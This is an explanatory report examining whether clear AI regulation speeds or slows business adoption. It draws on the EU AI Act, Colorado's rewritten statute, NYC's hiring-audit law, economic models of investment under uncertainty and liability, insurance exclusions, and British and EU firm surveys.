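# Do clear AI rules speed or slow adoption by businesses? The empirical evidence

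## What is a clear rule, and how is AI adoption measured?

In the 2020s, several governments passed laws specifically for artificial intelligence, including the European Union's AI Act and a Colorado statute, both passed in 2024. Economists, lawyers and lobbyists disagree about whether such laws slow or speed AI adoption. A firm has adopted AI if it uses at least one AI technology in its work.

In the spring of 2026, a Denver employer thinking of buying software to rank job applications could not have learned from its lawyer what Colorado would require by the summer. The state's 2024 statute was due to take effect on 30 June. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April while a lawsuit against the statute ran, and that the governor signed a replacement law in May. The duties under the new law begin on 1 January 2027, according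 to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). The attorney general has until the same date to write rules clarifying one of them, a firm's duty to give an explanation to an applicant whom the software helped reject.

People who oppose AI rules predict that the duties themselves will deter this employer. Notices, records and human review of contested rejections all cost money, so software that was barely worth buying before no longer is. Others predict that a clear rule would speed adoption, even if it cost money to obey. In their view, the employer is waiting because it cannot estimate its legal risk, meaning the expected cost of fines, lawsuits and forced withdrawal, and a clear rule would remove that uncertainty.

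Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, find some empirical support for the first position and stronger evidence for the second. Most of that evidence concerns research spending, patents and new products, though, and buying somebody else's ranking tool is a different decision. The two predictions can also both be true, because a new statute normally adds duties and removes doubts at the same time. Either the cost of complying or the gain from no longer waiting can be larger.

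The software's maker and the employer also have different legal roles. Under the AI Act's definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses one in its work. An employer that builds its own ranking tool and puts it into service under its own name is both. Adoption figures count mainly deployers, but much of the research on technology regulation covers start-ups and their investors, so its findings may not hold for the employer in Denver.

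### Four properties of a rule

The debate tends to conflate four things. Stringency is how much a rule demands or forbids. Clarity is how well a firm can tell in advance what the rule requires. Stability is whether the rule will start on the announced date and stay the same long enough for the firm's investment to pay off. Predictability of enforcement is how well the firm can foresee how authorities will respond to a breach. Regulatory clarity in the full sense covers enforcement as well as wording. Legal uncertainty is the absence of that clarity, including doubt about whether a rule will change or start on time. Strict and mild rules alike can be clear or vague.

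A ban is the plainest case of a rule that is both strict and clear, though it can be less clear to some firms than to others. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, forbids AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It is clear to deployers, the firms that use AI systems, that they must not use AI for this purpose. The ban is partly unclear to providers, the firms that sell the systems, because it also covers systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. What counts as adequate changes with the state of the art.

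New York City's Local Law 144 is also fairly clear but requires much less. An employer may use an automated hiring tool if the tool has had a bias audit and the employer gives the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

In mid-2026, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were both strict and unclear. A system is high-risk if its use is one the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit scoring. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias and run a quality management system, among other things. But the technical standards for showing compliance were late, and countries were late in setting up their national authorities. The amending regulation gives these delays as the reason for postponing the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December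 2027. Mondaq notes that the new date applies to AI in employment.

The remaining case, lenient and unclear, is what an employer faces where no AI law exists. Nobody requires an audit or a notice beforehand, but general negligence and discrimination law still applies, and courts work out what it means for a new technology only after somebody sues. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of personnel software, in 2023, alleging that companies using its platform had turned him down for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that a judge in San Francisco let the main claims go ahead in June 2026. One of those claims is that the software treats gaps in employment history as a sign of disability. The judge also rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law does not reach applicants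 and jobs outside the state.

Workday denies wrongdoing, and the ruling did not decide whether its tools discriminate, so an employer that wondered in 2023 whether such software was lawful still had no firm answer three years later. The legal exposure is substantial. Sellers cites court filings that put rejected applications at about 1.1 billion, and lawyers who warn that employers are responsible for bias in the tools they buy. Colorado's new AI act leaves general discrimination law in place and settles only how courts divide fault between developer and deployer.

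Colorado is also the obvious example of instability. According to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*, the 2024 statute would have required risk management programmes and impact assessments. Its replacement centres on notices, records and human review. An employer that spent early 2026 writing impact assessments prepared for duties that never took effect, and better drafting of the original statute would not have helped.

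A rule's enforcement can be unclear or change even when its text is clear and stable. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 and judged it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warns that enforcement may become stricter. The law's wording has not changed since the audit, but ignoring it has become riskier. Colorado's legislature planned enforcement more carefully. Until 2030, before taking action, the attorney general must give a firm 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the violation where possible. This reduces the risk to firms that misread the law in good faith.

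### Counting the firms that use AI

Researchers measure adoption in three main ways. Statistics offices survey firms of all sizes, central banks and universities survey senior executives, and companies that handle business payments search their records for AI subscriptions. Researchers use surveys of workers to check all three.

In the United States the official source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, sets it beside a survey of executives and one of workers. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) examines what happened when the Census Bureau reworded its question. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper published by the Bureau, weights the official answers by employment, and Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) comes from a company that manages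 corporate spending. Their figures, all for the same country within about six months, look like this:

| Measure | Period | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | October 2025 | about 10% | St. Louis Fed |
| Firms using AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% | Allen |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
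| Workers using generative AI in their jobs | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Firms in Ramp's data paying for AI | March 2026 | 50% | Ramp |
| Firms using AI according to executives, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |

Firm size explains part of the spread. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. A survey that counts every firm equally therefore mostly reflects small firms, while weighting by employment gives more influence to large employers, which use AI more. Allen thinks differences of this kind are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. The Census data suggest they are not enough, because weighting by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points between the official 18% and the executives' 78%. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rate of just 37%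 even among firms with at least 250 employees.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how surveys define AI use. Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. In November it asked about any business function instead, and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once, because firms could now report AI in marketing, administration or finance. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, shows firms a list of eight technologies, so a manager who would answer no to a general question about AI may well spot one the firm uses, such as speech recognition. The St. Louis Fed found that in European countries the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production, so the old American figure is not comparable with the European one.

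Measured adoption also depends on who answers the survey. About a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents say they do not know whether their firm uses AI. Chief executives and finance directors have a better view of the whole firm, but Allen points out that they may feel pressure to report using AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI. It notes that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. The survey's UK figure is 71%, while the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of UK firms with ten or more employees were using AI in June 2026.

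Payment records aren't distorted by faulty memory or boasting, but they have a sampling problem. Ramp's data cover only its customers, more than 70,000 firms according to TechInformed, and those firms are probably keener on new software than the average business. Payment records also miss free tools, systems that firms build themselves, and AI features inside other programs, as JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* acknowledges of its own data.

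None of these rates measures how much a firm uses AI. The British adopters use about 1.6 AI technologies each, up from 1.4 in late 2023, and only a tenth of them told ONS that they use AI extensively. Eurostat publishes a stricter measure, extensive adoption, which counts only firms that use at least three AI technologies. A worse problem for judging the effect of rules is that the rates don't distinguish between uses of AI. A firm whose marketing staff draft leaflets with a chatbot counts the same as one whose software ranks job applicants, although a hiring law affects only the second. A law could therefore halve the use of AI in hiring without changing the headline rate.

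### Separating a rule's effect from the general rise

In the ONS figures, adoption among firms with ten or more employees rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. If a country with this record had introduced an AI law halfway through, adoption would be much higher after the law than before it, whether the law had sped up the rise, slowed it or had no effect. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between these cases because it doesn't include an estimate of what firms would have done without the law.

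The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar unaffected group. Say that one state passes a hiring law, and the share of its firms using AI in hiring goes from 10% to 16%. In a neighbouring state without the law, the share goes from 20% to 30% over the same period. The calculation is

(16 − 10) − (30 − 20) = 6 − 10 = −4.

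Adoption rose in the state with the law, but by 4 percentage points less than in the neighboring state, so the method's estimate is that the law reduced the increase by 4 points.

This comparison assumes that, without the law, both states would have gained the same number of percentage points. If they would instead have grown at the same rate, the result reverses. Adoption grew by half in the neighbouring state, so the first state would have reached 15% without the law. It actually reached 16%, so the law seems to have raised adoption by one point. Researchers therefore look for groups that start from similar levels and whose adoption rates moved together for some time before the rule.

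Other problems can bias the comparison. Firms may react before a law starts, as Colorado employers did when they prepared for June 2026, so the "before" figure may already include some of the law's effect. A national employer may adopt one hiring procedure for every state, so the law also changes behaviour in the comparison group. Changes in the survey can also look like effects of a rule. Allen found that when the Census Bureau reworded its question, the reported rate jumped by 10.6 points in professional services and 7.5 in manufacturing. A study comparing those two industries across that date could find an "effect" of about 3 points that no rule had caused.

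Even a sound estimate measures the effect of the rule as a whole. If adoption in hiring fell behind after the AI Act, the estimate would combine the effects of the duties, the missing standards, the shifting start date and the expected enforcement. Isolating the effect of clarity requires a case where the duties stay the same and only firms' knowledge of them improves, such as when a regulator publishes detailed instructions for an existing requirement.

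## Why might a clear rule speed adoption, and why might it slow it?

When a regulator publishes detailed instructions for a duty that already exists, firms that were holding off until they knew the law can start using AI. But firms that were using it carelessly, because they assumed nobody would enforce a vague duty, now have a reason to cut back. Clear instructions can also change what compliance costs, how customers and staff feel about the technology, and whether insurers will cover it.

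### The value of waiting

Suppose a firm is considering an AI system that costs 100 to build and install, and it can't recover that money later. Within a year the legislature will choose between two versions of a rule. The system is worth 150 to the firm under the lenient version and 70 under the strict one, and the firm thinks the two are equally likely.

Investing now gains 10 on average, because the average value is 110. But the firm can also wait a year and invest only if the rule turns out to be lenient. That gives it an even chance of gaining 50, one year late. At an interest rate of 10%, this is worth

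0.5 × 50 / 1.1 ≈ 23

today. So the firm waits, even though the project is profitable on average. The difference of about 13 is the value of waiting: what a firm gains by delaying an investment it cannot undo until it knows more.

Now suppose the legislature settles at once on a compromise that makes the system worth 110. The firm gains 10 by investing now and about 9 by investing next year, so it invests now. The compromise removes the uncertainty but is no more generous than the average of the two versions. The firm would invest even under a known rule stricter than that average, such as one that made the system worth 105. But if the known rule makes the system worth 70, the firm never invests.

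A clear rule may also change only when firms adopt AI. There is an even chance that the firm invests once the legislature announces which of the two original versions it will adopt, whether the announcement comes today or next year. A jump in adoption just after a rule is settled may therefore consist mostly of investments that firms had postponed.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983) uses this trade-off to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. According to the 1980 working paper behind the article, a firm should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will turn out to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, delay costs about 2, because the profit under the lenient rule arrives a year late. The expected loss from a mistake is 15, because the firm has a one-half chance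 of losing 30.

How much the firm would gain under the lenient rule hardly matters in this comparison. The firm would still wait if that rule made the system worth 200 instead of 150, but it would invest at once, without knowing which version was coming, if the strict rule made the system worth 97 instead of 70. A government that can't yet finish a rule could therefore still speed investment by credibly ruling out the harshest versions.

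Bernanke also points out that uncertainty delays investment only if it is likely to shrink soon, because otherwise the firm learns nothing by waiting. An employer in a state with no AI law, where the courts may take years to settle the matter, has less reason to wait than a Colorado employer had in the spring of 2026, when the legislature was about to act. Announcing a law can therefore slow adoption before the law imposes any duty.

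The standard textbook on the subject is Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under uncertainty* (1994). According to an earlier survey, Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), waiting has value only if the firm cannot undo the investment and can still invest later. A firm that expects a competitor to take its market in the meantime does not meet the second condition. In the example, it would invest at once if delay cost it a further 13 or more.

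Pindyck infers that stable and credible policy may do more for investment than tax incentives. In the example, the firm would invest immediately only if a permanent subsidy covered about 23 of the 100, because it could also collect the subsidy after waiting. But Pindyck concedes that the theory doesn't show how large the effect is in practice, and the literature at the time was largely theoretical.

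### A subscription the firm can cancel

Many firms rent AI by the month or year. Suppose a firm can rent the same system for 10 a year, which at 10% interest is equivalent to paying 100 once. The system brings in 15 a year under the lenient rule and 7 under the strict one.

In the first year the firm expects to gain 1, since the average benefit is 11. If the rule turns out to be strict, the firm cancels, having lost 3 instead of 30, and if the rule is lenient, the firm keeps the subscription. Subscribing now is worth about 24 in total, compared with 23 for waiting, so the firm has no reason to delay.

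This result depends on low set-up costs. If the firm cancels, it can't recover the money it spent on connecting the software to personnel records, training staff and writing the documents that a law requires. If these costs exceed about 1.7, a sixth of the annual fee, the firm does better to wait. The threshold is low because the expected gain in the first year is small. A tool that paid for itself within weeks could justify much higher set-up costs.

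The value of waiting should therefore matter most to providers and to deployers that build AI deep into their operations, and least to a firm whose marketing staff want a chatbot. A large effect on expensive projects might not show up in headline adoption rates, because those rates also count firms that only use a chatbot.

### Liability under a vague standard

Negligence law requires "reasonable" care without listing duties. Craswell and Calfee (1986) showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* that such vagueness can make firms careless as well as cautious. They had set out the underlying model in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission.

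In the model, a vague standard weakens a firm's incentive to take care because the firm may escape liability even if it behaves badly. But it also strengthens that incentive, because taking more care reduces the firm's chance of having to pay for any of the harm it causes.

For example, an employer might be deciding how many applications its software may reject without a human check. More automation saves money but wrongly rejects more people. The employer has reached the point that is best for everyone taken together, where a further step would save it 10 and do 10 of additional harm. The harm so far is 100, and the employer thinks there is a 30% chance a court would hold it liable.

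If the further step raises that chance by 2 percentage points, the employer's expected liability rises by

0.30 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 5.

The step saves 10, so the employer automates too much. If the step instead raises the chance of liability by 10 points, the sum is 3 + 10 = 13, which is more than the step saves, so the employer automates too little.

The second case is likely when courts broadly agree where the line lies but firms can't see it exactly, because a little more care then adds a lot of protection. When rulings vary widely, extra care adds little protection, and firms tend to be careless. Both distortions can appear even if firms are indifferent to risk, as Calfee and Craswell assume, and courts are as likely to err in one direction as in the other.

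The result depends heavily on how courts calculate damages. In the example, a liable employer pays for all the harm. If it paid only for the harm beyond what a careful employer would have caused, a small violation would cost it almost nothing, and employers in the model would take too little care, never too much.

A precise standard, set at the right level, removes both distortions, so overcautious firms automate more and careless firms automate less. People who expect clarity to raise adoption are assuming, often without saying so, that most firms are overcautious. The growth in lawsuits gives that assumption some support. Insurance Journal (2026) cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But a growth rate doesn't show how likely any one employer is to face a claim, and most of the litigation so far concerns matters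 such as copyright, privacy and statements to investors, as well as discrimination.

In the model, a firm can adjust how much care it takes. In practice, it can also avoid the liability by giving up the activity, as some suppliers of materials for medical implants did.

### Compliance costs that don't depend on size

Suppose a law requires an annual audit of hiring software that costs every employer $10,000, and the software saves $5 per application. An employer needs 2,000 applications a year to break even. One with 100,000 applications still saves $490,000 after paying for the audit, but one with 1,000 would lose $5,000, so it doesn't buy the software.

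Suppose $4,000 of the cost goes to lawyers who work out what the audit must contain. If the regulator publishes a template that replaces this advice, the break-even point falls to 1,200 applications. The audit is as demanding as before, but employers with between 1,200 and 2,000 applications can now afford it. But if a state that previously required no audit introduces the law and the template together, the remaining $6,000 is a new cost, and employers with fewer than 1,200 applications are worse off than with no rule.

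Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that fixed compliance costs and regulatory uncertainty both fall harder on small firms, because large firms have legal departments and can more easily absorb costs or delay. Their evidence on compliance costs comes mainly from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so applying it to AI is an inference.

The effect also depends on which firm has to comply. If the law requires the provider to commission the audit, a single audit can serve thousands of customers and add little to the price. If every deployer needs its own, even a small employer pays for a full audit. The burden on providers may still reduce the number of products on sale, particularly from start-ups.

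A high fixed cost, such as an expensive audit, could noticeably lower the share of firms using AI in hiring but barely change the rate weighted by employment, because most firms are small while most workers are in larger ones.

### Trust among customers and staff

Advocates of regulation often argue that people will use AI more readily if they believe the law protects them. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent survey on the subject, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Seventy per cent of them think AI regulation is necessary, and only 43% think current laws are adequate.

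Those answers show demand for regulation, but they don't show that people would use more AI once it is regulated. In the same survey, 54% are wary of trusting AI, yet 66% use it regularly and 72% accept its use. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people trust AI's technical ability more than its safety or its effects on society, so they use it for the benefits despite their worries. If so, more trust might make existing users more comfortable without adding many new ones.

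Comparing countries gives the trust argument more support. In advanced economies 39% of people trust AI and 58% use it regularly, while in emerging economies 57% trust it and 80% use it regularly. But 50% of people in emerging economies have had some training in AI, compared with 32% in advanced economies, and training could raise both trust and use. Using AI may also build trust, so either explanation could account for the pattern without a law playing any part.

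Experiments with certification labels can give better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers can show people the same hiring tool and, for a randomly chosen half, add a label certifying an independent audit. Any systematic difference in willingness to use the tool then comes from the label. But these experiments measure the response to a label that people have just read, and customers never see most of what an AI law requires. The requirements they do see could make them less willing to use AI tools. For example, a notice that software ranked their applications may alarm people who hadn't known it.

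Distrust seems to be a serious obstacle for businesses in some countries. For *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. In Germany and France, scepticism among employees or customers was one of the top barriers to generative AI. American and Asian firms were more open to it but struggled to find qualified experts. The EU had already passed a strict law, the AI Act, which had evidently not dispelled the scepticism. But the Act's high-risk duties had not yet begun, so the survey can't show whether people would trust AI more once firms had to obey them.

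Employees don't always wait for their employer's decision, either. Gillespie and colleagues found that most employees who use AI at work rely on free public tools rather than ones their employer provides. Almost half admit to breaking company policy and to uploading sensitive company information. An employer that postpones buying AI until the law is clear may therefore have staff who already use it, with less supervision than a purchased system would get. Despite its caution, this employer may face more legal risk than one that has adopted AI.

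### Insurance

A firm that can insure against lawsuits can replace an unpredictable bill with a known premium. Until recently, American businesses often had some cover for AI by default, because ordinary liability policies didn't mention it. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most insurers build on, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI. The broadest clause removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" the technology.

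Insurers moved quickly. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed by April to use these clauses or their own equivalents. By the middle of the year, a review of state filings found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states. The review counted records in filings, not policies held by businesses. In July an executive at Verisk, the parent of the Insurance Services Office, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the new forms.

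The exclusions affect some uses of AI much more than others. A contractor whose AI-assisted safety plan contributes to an injury could lose cover under the broadest exclusion. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, found no replacement cover from state-licensed insurers, known as the admitted market. An employer sued over biased hiring software would normally claim on its employment practices policy, which the new exclusions don't apply to.

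Even that policy may not clearly cover AI losses. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list employment practices insurance among the older types of cover that leave this unclear. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that insurers are sorting AI risks by type. Munich Re, for example, emphasises cover for models whose performance deteriorates, while Armilla emphasises cover for false output. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, and insurers may pay out less than their product pages suggest.

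More than 90% of the businesses in Jia and colleagues' survey see a need for insurance against AI risks, and over two thirds say they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These answers may overstate demand, because the respondents didn't have to buy anything and were people involved in buying insurance.

Clearer law would help with only some of the insurers' problems. If a statute specified what a careful employer must do, an insurer could check whether a customer was doing it and better predict how a court would rule. Required audits would also give insurers information about customers' systems that is now hard to get. Jia and colleagues recommend shared standards partly for these reasons.

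But insurers also lack a record of past losses, and a single fault can produce many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated AI camera on a production line that passes an entire defective batch. Leung and colleagues see a larger version of the problem because many firms depend on the same few AI models, so one failure could cause losses for many policyholders at once. Rules about notices or human review would not remove that risk.

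New legal duties can even widen the gap in insurance cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. According to Insurance Journal, it excludes claims that a policyholder breached any legal duty concerning its use of AI. A firm with such a policy would therefore be uninsured if it were sued for breaching a new AI duty.

The exclusions are unclear too. Verisk's definition of generative AI includes any trained system able to create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. It isn't obvious whether a numerical score for a job applicant counts as a response. Lyons expects disputes over what the new wording covers, so a firm could face a clear statute and still not know what its policy would pay for. None of these sources measures whether firms that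 lost cover then used less AI, so the effect of insurance on adoption remains a plausible guess.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

The mechanisms predict different patterns when a regulator makes an existing duty clearer without making it stricter:

| Mechanism | What should happen | Where the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Value of waiting | Postponed projects go ahead soon after the rule is settled, if they are still profitable | Systems with high costs that firms can't recover |
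| Vague liability | Overcautious firms use more AI and careless firms use less | Uses that often lead to lawsuits |
| Fixed compliance costs | Firms spend less on legal advice, and more small firms adopt | Small deployers with duties of their own |
| Trust | Customers and staff accept AI more readily, if they know about the rule | Uses that customers and staff can see |
| Insurance | Exclusions disappear or premiums fall, and adoption rises afterwards | Firms that couldn't survive a large claim |

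Average adoption is a poor measure of how clear liability rules affect businesses, because increases at some can offset decreases at others. Employers' practices, such as how often they check automated rejections, would be more informative. If clear rules are working, the practices of careful and careless employers should become more similar.

Waiting and fixed costs are easy to confuse because both can hold back small firms, but they do so at different times. Firms that are waiting should start to invest once the rule is settled, whereas a fixed cost deters them from when the duty takes effect for as long as it lasts.

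The EU's postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties should have opposite effects depending on what holds employers back. If the main obstacle is compliance costs, purchases of hiring software should rise during the delay, especially subscriptions that employers can cancel before the duties begin. If employers are mainly waiting for clearer rules, investment in expensive systems of their own should stall until the missing technical standards appear, then rise even though the duties are about to start.

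## Do firms say that unclear law holds them back?

Statistics offices and regulators regularly ask firms why they don't use AI, or don't use more of it. In the European Union's official survey for 2025, 54% of the firms that had considered AI but weren't using it said that the legal consequences were unclear. This is consistent with firms waiting for clearer rules, but the 54% describes a small group of firms, many of which also gave other reasons.

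### The group behind Eurostat's 54%

Eurostat surveys firms with at least ten workers, excluding those in farming, mining and finance. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports Eurostat data on firms that had considered AI but weren't using it. Of these firms, 70.3% lacked the expertise, 53.6% found the legal consequences unclear, and 52.7% worried about breaching data protection rules. Only 17.8% said AI would be of no use to them. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) also ranks lack of skills first, ahead of legal uncertainty and data protection concerns.

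The firms in this group make up only 11.1% of all the firms that Eurostat covers. The share of all firms that named unclear legal consequences is therefore

0.536 × 11.1% ≈ 6%.

About 8% of firms cite a lack of expertise. Another 20% were already using AI. About 69% had never considered it, and the survey doesn't record why.

Among EU firms that considered AI but did not adopt it, 54% blame unclear law. The firms that blame unclear law make up 6% of all EU firms, which is still a lot when only 20% use AI at all.

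Larger firms are more likely to say that unclear law keeps them from using AI. Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* reports that in 2025 unclear legal consequences put off 7.5% of all firms with 50 to 249 employees and 8.1% of all those with at least 250. The gap is wider among firms that don't use AI, because 55% of the largest firms already use it and so could not give a reason for not using it. Among firms without AI, about 18% of the largest named unclear law, compared with 11% of the medium-sized ones and 7% of firms of all sizes.

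The argument about fixed costs would suggest the opposite. If uncertainty weighs most on firms without a legal department, small firms should complain most. The argument may be wrong, but a likelier explanation is that large firms have lawyers who read the contract and find the problem, while small firms without AI have usually never reached the contract stage.

### The British surveys

The UK had no AI statute in 2025, yet firms there complained about unclear regulation too. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, surveyed 3,500 private firms with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025. Interviewers asked firms without AI what, if anything, prevented them from adopting it, and firms with AI what had done so in the past. Of the firms surveyed, 28% cited unclear or uncertain regulation, far fewer than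 cited having no identified use for AI (71%), limited skills (60%) or a lack of tools for developing AI models (48%).

The gap between this 28% and the EU's 6% doesn't show that British firms suffer far more from unclear law, because DSIT asked all firms, including the many that had never thought seriously about AI. Someone who has never looked into a technology can easily agree that its regulation is uncertain. The British firms most like Eurostat's group are the 219 that planned to adopt AI but hadn't yet, and 43% of them named unclear regulation. The EU figure is 54%, but the surveys differ in their wording and in the firms they cover, so the 11-point difference can't be attributed to the AI Act.

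DSIT also asked firms how significant each barrier was. Of those that named unclear regulation, 72% called it significant, which placed it third, behind ethical concerns (80%) and high costs (76%). The ranking is a little misleading, since only the firms that named a barrier rated it. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all firms for which a barrier is both present and significant:

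| Barrier | Firms naming it | Of those, calling it significant | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identified use | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

About a fifth of British firms regarded unclear regulation as a significant obstacle to using AI, more than said the same of cost. This gives some support to the case for clearer rules. But more than twice as many firms saw no use for AI, and regulators can do little to change that.

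DSIT's follow-up interviews give some idea of what firms meant. A manager at a mid-sized retailer had heard government regulation of AI discussed on the news but thought there "really isn't any". An architecture practice wanted to know who would be liable if an AI tool made a mistake in a building design. The manager was describing the absence of an AI law, not a badly drafted one, and the architects had a question about professional liability that an AI statute might or might not answer.

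The government repeated the survey in early 2026, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that skills were the largest barrier this time. Limited skills or understanding held back 67% of firms that used AI and 78% of those planning to, while 65% of non-adopters saw no clear business case or proven return.

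Barriers of every kind look less important in a much larger official survey. The ONS survey of June 2026, with replies from 38,637 firms, asked whether anything had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the last three months. Among firms with at least ten employees, 41% reported no barriers. In DSIT's 2025 survey, at most about 5% of firms said that nothing stood in their way. British business can't have changed that much in a year. Firms report fewer barriers when asked about delays in the last three months than when asked about anything that has ever stood in their way.

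Regulation was among the less common obstacles firms cited in the ONS survey, along with employees' concerns and the availability of products. Lack of expertise was more common, cited by about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees, and between 7% and 14% of firms cited cost, depending on their size. But the survey excludes finance and insurance, where the law is likely to matter more.

### Burden and unclear law, asked about separately

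A firm that says in a survey that regulation is holding it back may mean that the rules demand too much, or that it can't tell what they demand. Most surveys either don't offer both answers or don't link them to a particular law. The exception is the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The two regulators asked 118 firms how much each of several areas of law constrained their use of AI, and then what kind of constraint it was.

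Firms cited data protection more often than any other regulatory constraint. 23% called it a large constraint, 29% a medium one and 10% a small one. 33% of the firms said the problem with data protection rules was a high burden, compared with 23% for the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and 20% for the FCA's other regulations.

Fewer firms complained that rules were unclear than that they were burdensome. Intellectual property rights drew the most complaints about clarity, from 18% of firms, followed by the Consumer Duty at 13% and rules on resilience and cyber security at 11%. Data protection wasn't among these top three, so at most 11% of firms found it unclear, and at least three times as many called it burdensome. Firms were a little under twice as likely to call the Consumer Duty burdensome as to call it unclear.

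Data protection law has been in force in its present form since 2018, and banks employ people who know it well, so they complain mainly that it is too strict. On intellectual property, firms complained mostly that the law was unclear, because courts and legislators hadn't settled how copyright applies to training AI models. The respondents seem to have distinguished strict law from unclear law, which makes their answers better evidence than surveys with thirty times as many firms.

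The survey has weaknesses. With 118 respondents, the 33% stands for about 39 firms and the 18% for about 21, so the gap between them could be several points smaller or larger. More than half of the respondents were banks (50 UK and 18 international). Three quarters of the firms already used AI, so the survey is more about what limits firms that use AI than about what keeps others from starting. The firms were also answering their own regulators, with help from the officials who supervise them. Although the published results are anonymous, a bank might find it less awkward to tell its supervisor that the rules are burdensome than to admit that it doesn't understand them.

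Burden and lack of clarity also overlap more than the percentages suggest. A bank that pays lawyers for six months to find out what a rule requires will experience the rule as a burden, though the cause is vagueness. DRCF's *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation* (2026), from a forum through which several British regulators coordinate their work, found that practitioners put a "formidable investment" into interpreting guidance, negotiating positions and drafting contracts while the case law kept changing. Some of the 33% under burden probably belongs under lack of clarity, though only a large shift would reverse their order.

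Even in this heavily regulated industry, other constraints were more widespread than the law. About 81% of firms said that access to skills constrained them to some degree, and as many said the same of the safety, security and robustness of AI models, compared with 62% for data protection. But 23% called data protection a large constraint, close to the 25% for skills.

### Why some surveys find much more demand for clarity

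The highest figures come from surveys that ask what firms want. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators in 151 jurisdictions. Clearer regulatory guidance was a top priority for 69% of the financial firms and 67% of the vendors.

In the same survey, 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level. If the same firms answered both questions, at least half were both adopting AI and asking for clearer guidance, so the 69% that wanted guidance can't all be counted as holding back. Firms can ask for guidance without giving anything up, and few managers would say they prefer vague rules. Regulators were even more likely than firms to want clearer guidance, at 79%.

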